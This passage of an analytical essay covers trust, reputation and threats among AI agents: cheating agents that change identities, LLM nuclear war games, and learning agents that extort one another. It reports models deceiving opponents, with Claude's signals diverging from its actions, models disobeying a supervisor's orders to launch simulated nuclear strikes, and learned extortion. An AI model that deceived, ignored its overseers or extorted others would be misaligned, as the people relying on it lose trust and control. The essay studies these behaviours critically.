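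Carrying ratings forward did not protect agents that believed the others' announcements. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82 and the others averaged 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama did even worse when it heard all the other announcements before making its own. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, long enough for any agent to notice that the announcements were false.

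The result was different when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the others, so a simple ranking of models by honesty can't predict which will exploit which. Every group used trust ratings, so the experiment also can't show whether play would have been worse without them.

In 2022, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind published work on agents for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate agreements that the rules don't enforce. Some of these agents sanctioned players who broke an agreement, using a reputation for carrying out threats to make others keep their promises. Diplomacy players also stay at the same board, so a cheat can't escape by moving on to opponents who don't know about the cheating.

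### When an agent can discard a bad name

Reputation deters cheating only if a cheat has to keep its name, and software can often get a new one easily. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives AI agents a public identity and a record of customer feedback, but doesn't tie either to a verified person or company. An agent could build up a good record, steal its customers' money and return under a new identity.

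Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled this choice. An agent handles business worth v per round, and v grows with how good its ratings are and how long its record is. If it is honest, it earns a fee f on each unit of business. If it cheats, it takes a larger share θ once, pays a cost κ to re-enter under a new name, and starts again with a newcomer's business, v₀. In the simplest case, where ratings change so slowly that v stays constant, an agent remains honest if

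fv/(1 − δ) ≥ θv − κ + δW.

The left side is the value of charging honest fees forever. On the right, W is the new identity's value to the agent. It is the larger of fv₀/(1 − δ), the value of being honest from then on, and (θv₀ − κ)/(1 − δ), the value of cheating and changing its name every round.

In the paper's baseline, the fee is 6 per cent, a cheat can take 70 per cent, a new name costs 0.05, and a newcomer gets business of 0.01. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, an agent with business of 0.25 can earn 0.06 × 0.25/0.1 = 0.15 by staying honest. If it cheats, it takes 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and pays 0.05 for a new name. The new identity is worth 0.06 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.006, or 0.0054 after discounting. Cheating therefore brings in about 0.130, less than the 0.15 from honesty, so the agent stays honest.

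Suppose the agent's reputation then improves until its business reaches 0.8. Honesty is worth 0.48, but cheating is worth 0.56 − 0.05 + 0.0054, or about 0.515, so the agent cheats. It starts cheating when business reaches about 0.45. Each extra unit of business adds 0.6 to the value of staying honest and 0.7 to the value of cheating, so in this case a better reputation makes the agent less trustworthy. Gatta and colleagues show that this happens whenever θ(1 − δ) exceeds f.

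Changing one or two of the numbers can reverse the result:

| Business | δ | Other change | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | none | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | none | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | none | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | new names are free | 0.150 | 0.238 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | newcomers get business of 0.2 | 0.960 | 2.220 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | stake of 10 per cent | 0.456 | 0.435 |

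In the third row, more patience makes the agent honest again. In the fourth, agents can change names freely, so cheating is worthwhile even for the agent with little business, which can now steal small amounts under one name after another. In the fifth, customers are so generous to newcomers that even a patient agent prefers to keep cheating and starting again under a new name. Where names are easy to replace, customers therefore have to treat newcomers with suspicion, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

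These figures probably understate the temptation, because they assume that a newcomer never rebuilds its business. If it can, the new name is worth more. The model also leaves out agents that run several identities at once and have those identities give each other good reviews. The model is theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues did not test it on data from real agent markets.

A reputation for toughness would also be weaker if agents could easily change their names. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak chain fights because accommodating one entrant would permanently reveal its weakness. If it could reopen under another name, and competitors again saw a 1 per cent chance that it was tough, it would lose little by being exposed. Competitors would come to expect most new names to belong to weak chains, and the suspicion of toughness that deterred them would shrink.

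The last row of the table shows one remedy, in which the agent deposits a stake equal to 10 per cent of the business it handles and loses the stake if it cheats. Tying up the money costs an honest agent 3 per cent of the stake each round in this example, which lowers the value of honesty from 0.48 to 0.456, but the value of cheating falls further. Gatta and colleagues found that a larger stake can also lead an honest agent to put less effort into its work, so they recommend a stake just large enough to prevent cheating. Both the agent and its customers also have to trust somebody to hold the stake and decide fairly whether the agent has cheated.

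## Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Two nuclear-armed states in a crisis restrain each other mainly with threats, because they have no third party that is sure to confiscate a deposit if one of them attacks. Carrying out those threats might ruin the threatener too.

### When a target gives way

A threat works if the target expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding. Suppose conceding costs the target C, the threatened damage is D, and the target thinks the threatener will carry out the threat with probability q. The target should then concede if

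qD > C.

In the earlier example, the target could give up 4 units to avoid losing 10, so it should give in if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the threatener will carry out the threat. If the damage were 100 units, any chance above 4 per cent would be enough. A nuclear threat can therefore work even on an opponent that thinks the weapons are very unlikely to be used.

The target must also believe that conceding will make it safer. If the threatener would strike with probability r even after a concession, the condition becomes (q − r)D > C. A threatener that seems equally likely to strike whether or not the target concedes gains nothing from its threat, however destructive its weapons are.

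The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1960s shaped thinking about nuclear strategy, distinguished deterrence from compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, while compellence uses one to make the opponent do something, such as withdraw. In either case, the threatener has to convince the target that it might follow through, although no sane government would choose a nuclear war.

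One way to make a threat credible is commitment. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have left the United States little choice but to fight. Schelling's other method was the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener takes a step that might start a war by accident, rather than promising to start one, and leaves the risk in place until the target gives way.

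Suppose A would lose 8 by backing down, B would lose 4, and each would lose 100 in a war. B won't believe that A would deliberately start a war and lose 100 to save 8. But A can put its forces on alert, which creates a 5 per cent chance of war through a false alarm or a nervous officer. Each side's expected loss from that risk is 5. This is less than A would lose by backing down, so B can believe that A will take the risk. It is more than B would lose by conceding, so B gives way. B would hold out if the risk were 3 per cent, and A would rather back down if it were 9 per cent.

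Brinkmanship can in this way favour the side with more at stake, but it may also leave neither side with what it wants. If B also had 8 at stake, each side might accept a 5 per cent risk of war in each round in the hope that the other was about to yield. After ten rounds, the chance of war would be 40 per cent.

### Earlier war games with language models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first studies of how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security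 experts. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed what models decided.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones in Rivera's games. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Some of them disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

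### A crisis game for three models

In many of these studies, each agent made a single decision, so it had no chance to build or lose a reputation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play whole crises against each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games ran for 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

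The two states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Alpha had more nuclear warheads and a cautious leader, while Beta had a larger army and an unpredictable leader. Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. One of these tested Alpha's or Beta's standing with its allies, and the other two were versions of a contest between a rising and a declining power. The remaining four, with their deadlines, were a race for minerals (15 turns), a feared first strike (15 turns), a struggle for the regime's survival (20 turns) and a standoff over territory (12 turns).

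In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. According to the appendix, the opponent saw a signal only in the next turn, together with the action. This was too late for the opponent to be warned of the move the signal announced, but a conditional threat could still influence later moves.

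The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each a number, which they did not see:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, a test explosion, a threat to enemy forces |
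| 450 | Limited nuclear use |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy the opponent's cities |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Threats at 850 and 950 counted as only 350 in the territory calculation until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

Each model received a record of its opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns. If the opponent had taken a nuclear-level action far beyond what it had signalled, the record of this betrayal stayed in view for longer and faded by about 15 per cent a turn.

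Payne also added accidents. Any action of 125 or more had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that suffered the accident knew the move was unintended. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the prompt raised the possibility.

Nuclear signals in this game thus resembled Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, except that a player could win through the threatened disaster. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic war in the same turn. If only one side did, it could win.

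### How often threats worked

Payne counted how often an opponent de-escalated in the turn after a threat or a nuclear-level action:

| What he counted | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y") | 285 | 27% |
| Actions of 125 or more | 268 | 25% |
| Actions of 450 or more, in the main text | not given | 18% |
| Actions of 450 or more, in the appendix | 28 | 14% |

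The last two figures may differ by a single case, since five out of 28 is 18 per cent and four out of 28 is 14 per cent. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent as the rate after an opponent used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers every nuclear-level action, even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

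Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. His figures for conditional threats don't quite show this, because the 73 per cent of cases without de-escalation include both opponents that escalated and opponents that carried on as before. Some of those that carried on may have done what the threat demanded. If A warns B not to use nuclear weapons, and B keeps fighting with conventional ones, the threat may have worked, but Payne counts it as a failure. The paper also gives no rate of de-escalation after ordinary moves, so it is hard to tell what effect the threats had.

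Credibility made little difference to how often opponents de-escalated after a threat. GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude issued 34 and usually followed through. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's.

The rule for territory helps to explain why. If one side acts at 450 and the other matches it, neither gains. If the other side drops to 80, the gap is 370 points and that side loses territory at once, with no assurance that its opponent will stop. In terms of the earlier condition, C was high and r was close to q. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. They returned to their starting positions 45 times, about 7 per cent of their moves, and otherwise kept up some kind of pressure.

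### Signals and actions

Payne counted a signal as matching an action if the two were within 50 points. By this measure, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent.

How often Claude's actions matched its signals depended on how far it escalated. At escalation levels below 200, it matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, it matched them only 27 per cent of the time and went beyond them 70 per cent of the time. Above 500, it matched them 40 per cent of the time and went beyond them 60 per cent of the time. Payne describes this as a plan to build trust at low stakes and exploit it later.

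Part of the pattern comes from the measurement. Conventional military actions are mostly 10 points apart, so a model that announced military exercises (40) and launched a full-scale assault (80) counted as having done what it announced. Higher up, neighbouring actions are usually 100 points or more apart, so a difference of one step counted as a mismatch. Sorting by the action taken also affects the pattern. If Claude took an action near the top of the ladder and had announced something else, it had probably announced something lower.

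Judging by its written reasons, Claude deliberately deceived opponents at least some of the time. In one passage that Payne quotes, it predicted that its rival would expect restraint and said that a dramatic escalation would exploit that mistake.

Gemini often described its unpredictability as an asset, much like Richard Nixon's "madman theory", under which opponents give way to a leader who seems capable of anything. But Gemini won only four of its 12 games against the other models. An erratic opponent may seem more likely to carry out a threat, but also more likely to strike after a concession, which raises r along with q. The idea came partly from the prompt, which described Beta's leader as unpredictable and intuitive "with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when it explained its strategy.

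### How deadlines changed the winners

The deadline made a large difference to who won. These are the wins and losses, without the three games that models played against themselves:

| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. If deadlines had made no difference and each model had still won three of the six games, there would have been a one in 20 chance that all of Claude's wins came in the games without a deadline.

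GPT-5.2 was restrained when it thought there would always be another turn. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, so its stronger nuclear forces did not help it. In the condition for compliance, D was large but the opponents put q close to zero. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", chose limited nuclear use and won. In the standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. Claude's forecast was of little use because it relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved when it could still wait without losing.

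Payne also says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint in a struggle for regime survival against Gemini. On turn 18 it had signalled a nuclear threat (350) but kept to conventional operations (80). On turn 19 it signalled nuclear strikes (725) and chose them, but an accident raised the action to 1000. Gemini had expected a conventional attack. But GPT-5.2 had signalled this move truthfully, and under the rules Gemini could not see the signal until the move was over.

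These results fit Chupilkin's experiment, in which a known endpoint made every model attack. But the scenarios with deadlines also used more alarming language. In the feared first strike scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the regime-survival scenario, they were told that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios' content.

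He suggests that OpenAI's training with human raters, who tend to reward harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate unless defeat was imminent. That is possible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

### How many games went nuclear

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2. He reports strategic nuclear threats in 16 games (76 per cent).

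The 95 per cent figure covers games in which at least one action reached 450 or more. That includes the threats at 850 and 950, which do not involve firing anything, and actions that reached 450 only because of an accident. Models may therefore have deliberately used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

Press reports have added to the confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent for nuclear signalling, the same figure Payne gives for tactical use. That is the share of games in which both sides signalled; at least one side did in all of them. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent for tactical use and about half for strategic threats, while Payne gives 95 and 76 per cent. Live Science may have used rates per player, whereas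 Payne's are per game. Claude reached tactical use (450) in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 and GPT-5.2 in 64, an average of 76 per cent. The average for strategic threats was 43 per cent.

A single move could make a game count as nuclear. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, points out that each model took actions of 450 or more in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

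The same post objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict, yet still counted in the models' totals. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950, and accidents raised those choices to strategic nuclear war. In the third, which was about a feared first strike, Gemini chose it deliberately on turn 4, so Live Science is wrong to say that no model did. The criticism of the totals is fair, and it matters most for GPT-5.2, which Payne at one point calls "willing" to reach a level it never chose.

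### When both sides mean what they threaten

Payne argues that credible threats can make a crisis less stable, although deterrence theory usually treats them as a source of stability. Payne's evidence is a game between two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible. It was one of the quickest games in the tournament, reaching the nuclear level on turn 4 and ending on turn 7.

The argument makes sense if the two sides have made incompatible commitments, a danger Clifton called miscoordination. Suppose each side expects to get 0.4 of a prize by going to war, so both would prefer an even split. If each has committed to fight unless it gets at least 0.6, their demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole prize. Even if each fully believes the other's threat, neither can accept 0.5 without breaking its own commitment. Credible threats prevent war only when both sides can honour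 them at once, as when each promises to retaliate only if the other attacks.

The prompt pushed the two copies of Claude towards such a clash. One played a rising power whose failure would confirm its subordination, and the other played a declining power that would invite challenges around the world if it backed down. By turn 5 one copy was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. Two turns later that copy threatened its opponent's cities (850), while the opponent made a lesser threat (350). The copy that had been behind won the game.

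The claim that high credibility speeds up conflict rests on one game, although its logic is sound. The other games between copies of the same model do not support it as a general rule. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played all 40 turns of a different scenario and never went above 125. Two copies of Gemini had little credibility with each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

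If two agents' commitments may conflict, the agents could try to limit the damage. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal, something it would otherwise not care about, such as keeping a worthless token intact. It would bargain as if losing the token were as bad as losing a city. A threatener could then threaten the token and expect the same concessions as before, but if bargaining failed, it would destroy only the token. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the original bargaining would have gone. The parties don't have to predict the result or agree on who should win, but they must believe that the agent really values the token. If the agent gave in less often to threats against the token, a threatener would go back to threatening the city.

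### Whether the rules produced the escalation

*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a newsletter post drafted with the help of a language model, objects that the models were only trying to win, since the game rewarded territory and gave no points for keeping the peace. The objection is strong because one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, and the physical damage of a nuclear war did not count against the winner. Two players who cared only about winning would therefore have had no bargaining range.

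*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence for this view. Its AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, both in the first version and in a second where one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, but the players could describe their moves freely in all three, so the change of aim is the most likely cause of the difference.

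Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations of a war over Taiwan and of a larger conflict among the United States, China and Russia. Keay ran them hundreds of times, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. When nuclear weapons were used, their use was usually limited. Keay does not give detailed figures in the article, and he chose the doctrine and past cases that he supplied to the model.

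The rules alone cannot explain the models' behavior, since the models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at 125 or below for 40 turns. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the cause lies in the training texts. Writers on nuclear strategy have written a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. This could explain why all three models refused to concede, but not why GPT-5.2 held back for so long.

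The high number of knockouts is a separate problem. Payne says that 86 per cent of games ended this way, which would be 18, but his breakdown by type of game gives 19. A player that won by knockout never had to face retaliation or live with the destruction, much like the attacker in Chupilkin's game. If it valued victory more than continued peace, the prospect of future rounds would not deter it.

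The choice of models also limits the results. *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out that Anthropic had already replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 several months before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash came out. The three models tested have since fallen well behind the strongest systems. Payne expected newer models to supersede them soon and warned that 21 games were too few to establish all his findings firmly. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already used such systems to advise human strategists.

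Nobody seems to have published a rerun of his game with newer models. In the closest large test, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for advice on 151 scenarios written by experts, instead of having them compete. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

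Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose them more often. The five answers to the same question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. If a model's advice on a single decision varies that much, one game of 10 or 20 turns is a poor guide to how it would play another.

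League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with the same model and scenario, varying whether players choose their own aims or receive them, and whether they pick moves from a list or describe them freely. This would show how much of the escalation comes from the instruction to win and how much from the list of moves.

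## Learning agents that try to extort each other

The language models in Payne's war games did not retrain between crises, so a threat could affect only the crisis in which a model made it. When agents learn from their results, each agent's behavior also shapes what the other learns. An agent might give up points now to teach its opponent to cooperate, or it might teach its opponent to accept an unfair deal.

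### Why independent learners end up defecting

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. Its policy is the rule it currently follows, such as its chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. A naive learner improves its policy as if the opponent's policy were fixed.

Suppose two naive learners, A and B, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both start by moving at random. B's moves don't depend on A's, so A averages 3 a round by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. A learns to defect, and so does B. Once both defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 and learns not to do it again. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the equilibrium learners reach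 is not necessarily a good one.

B would learn something different if A's moves depended on B's. Suppose A cooperates 90 per cent of the time after B has cooperated and 10 per cent of the time after B has defected. By cooperating, B loses at most 2 points in the current round but makes A 80 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next, which is worth at least 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points to B. If δ is above about 0.83, B always does better by cooperating, and a naive learner in B's place will gradually learn to cooperate. A naive learner in A's place is unlikely to find this policy, because A loses points by returning favours until B has begun to respond.

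### A strategy that guarantees an unequal split

An agent that can teach its opponent to cooperate may also be able to keep most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple strategies that do this. They named them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. In the example below, A is the extorter, B is the victim, and A looks only at the last round:

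| Last round | Chance that A cooperates next | Change in A's cooperation | A's surplus minus three times B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column compares A's chance of cooperating next with its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In the last column, a player's surplus is what it earned in the round above the 1 that mutual defection pays. Every number in the third column is 1/26 of the number beside it. Over a long match, A's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes in the third column average out to zero. The last column must then average zero too, which means that

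A's average − 1 = 3 × (B's average − 1).

This holds whatever B does. The 3 is the extortion factor, and Press and Dyson showed that A can choose any factor of 1 or more. A factor of 1 gives a fair split, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in seven rounds out of 11 on average. B then earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 a round. A earns about 3.73, because it also gets 5 in each of the other four rounds. If B always defects, both end up earning 1 a round. B's gain above 1 is always a third of A's, so B can raise its own score only by raising A's even more. Always cooperating is still B's best reply.

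B can discover this by trial and error. Suppose both have been defecting and B cooperates once, which lowers its payoff by 1. A then cooperates with probability 7/26. If A does, and B goes back to defecting, A keeps cooperating for two rounds on average, and B gains 4 in each of them. The expected gain is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15. If later rounds count for less, the expected gain still exceeds the initial loss as long as δ is above about 0.63.

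Press and Dyson simulated a victim that kept making small changes to raise its own score against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. In every run the victim ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extorter 3.94 and the victim 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. A greedier extorter leaves its victim less reason to give in, since the victim's best score falls towards 1 as the factor grows.

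A victim that realises the extorter could change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, until the extorter asks for less. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. But refusing achieves nothing if the extorter has left its strategy running and can no longer respond. Being unable to respond commits the extorter to its demand, which makes the demand credible.

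When two such extorters meet, each enforces a surplus three times as large as the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Because of the zero in the table's second column, neither ever cooperates again after a single round of mutual defection. Two copies of the strategy that start by cooperating play about seven rounds on average before this happens. This weakness helps explain why, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes, extortionate strategies do not take over evolving populations.

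Extortion can work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the matches were long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extorters averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. The players may have given in partly because they saw no point in trying to change a computer's behavior, but the experiments don't establish that.

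In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open-weight language models in 30-round matches against fixed extortionate and generous strategies. Models trained to follow instructions often kept cooperating after an opponent had exploited them, which the paper calls "passive compliance". Reasoning models tended to pursue immediate payoffs, although several reciprocated more after a short reminder to maximise their total over all rounds. Full cooperation is the best reply in a long match against an extorter that will never change its strategy, so the compliance that Jung and colleagues treat as a failing is a mistake only if the extorter would settle for less.

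### Teaching an opponent that is also learning

Press and Dyson found their strategies with algebra, while machine-learning researchers have tried to build agents that learn for themselves how to influence an opponent's learning. This is called opponent shaping, and Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017).

A naive learner adjusts its own parameters, θ_A, to increase its expected total reward V_A(θ_A, θ_B), and treats the opponent's parameters θ_B as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

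V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

where Δθ_B is the step that B is about to take when it next learns. B learns from playing against A, so this step depends on θ_A. The LOLA agent works out how a small change in its own policy would alter B's step, and how B's new policy would then affect its own reward. In the earlier example, it could calculate that rewarding cooperation and punishing defection would make B more cooperative.

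In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners defected, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat. LOLA also scored highest in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a range of other learning algorithms. But the method requires the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them from its moves, and it assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

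Duque and colleagues presented a simpler method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average choice in the same situation. Advantage Alignment adds a term to A's usual learning signal that multiplies how well A's recent moves have turned out for A by how good the current move is for B. This term reinforces moves that help B when A has been doing well and discourages them when A has been doing badly. A therefore learns to cooperate after mutual cooperation and to defect after B has exploited it, which is close to tit for tat. A still has to estimate what is good for B, but it no longer has to calculate how B's parameters will change.

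Shaping an opponent through payoffs alone can take a very large number of games. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues had an algorithm called S# state its offers and threats in messages. It formed cooperative relationships with people in two-player games where both sides could see everything. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often failed to get people to cooperate when it could not send them messages, but it did much better with machines like itself.

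Meulemans and colleagues offered an explanation of why opponent shaping leads to cooperation. An agent gains most from a naive learner by extorting it, which means first training it to cooperate and then exploiting it. When two agents capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training therefore needs a mixed population, in which the more sophisticated agents learn to extort by playing naive learners and then learn to cooperate by playing one another. The naive agents learned after every batch of games, while the sophisticated ones learned less often and could watch their opponents change over several games.

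### How mutual extortion became cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They gave each agent a small neural network that takes in the whole match so far. Such an agent can adapt at two speeds. During a match, it changes its play in response to the opponent's behavior, although the network's weights stay the same. This is in-context learning, which large language models also do. Between matches, training changes the weights.

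Each match was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A learning agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agent had to work out from its opponent's moves which kind of opponent it was facing.

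Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). In PPI, the network learns to predict how a match will continue. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for both options and is more likely to choose the one with the better forecast. With either method, the agents learned to cooperate with each other in tests that used ten random starting points.

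The learning agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents. They also did so when each agent was told at the start of a match whom it was playing, through either a simple opponent's exact probabilities or a marker for another learner. An agent with this information doesn't have to watch its opponent and adapt, so a rival has less opportunity to shape its behaviour. The test without simple opponents also changed how PPI agents began their training. They normally studied 200,000 matches between simple opponents first, but in this test they studied random moves instead, so either change could have contributed to the result.

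To see how cooperation developed, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages, first training an agent only against simple opponents. Within a match, it learned to recognise how an opponent responded and to switch to the best reply. This lets it take advantage of fixed strategies that are easy to exploit, but also leaves it open to extortion. If an opponent rewards cooperation just enough and punishes defection, the agent's best reply is to give in, as it was for Press and Dyson's victim.

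The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation, and its victim earned at most 0.5. With PPI, the extorter took the larger share but earned only about 0.9, slightly less than from steady mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that the PPI victim may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better way to exploit its victim.

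Next, two extorters trained in this way played each other. During a match, each got the other to cooperate more, and training then reinforced the more cooperative play. The PPI agents learned to cooperate. The A2C agents also began to, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Cooperation between extorters is therefore less dependable than cooperation in the mixed population, where both methods succeeded.

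Two copies of Press and Dyson's strategy get stuck because the strategy is fixed and neither side can give way. The trained extorters made demands too, but they didn't get stuck because they could still respond to pressure, and their training could build on any gains from cooperating. In the mixed population, the simple opponents helped preserve this flexibility, because an agent that stopped adapting would have done worse in half of its matches.

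### What might change in larger games

Weis and colleagues tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with two players who each had two possible moves and could see exactly what the other had done. The PPI agents also needed a lot of practice, playing 600,000 matches over 30 phases of training after studying 200,000 others. Adversaries that meet in a handful of serious crises have no comparable chance to learn from their mistakes.

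The fixed length of the matches raises another doubt. Weis and colleagues say that, for networks this small, 100 rounds were enough to stand in for an endless game. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last one, and cooperation could then break down round by round, working back from the last.

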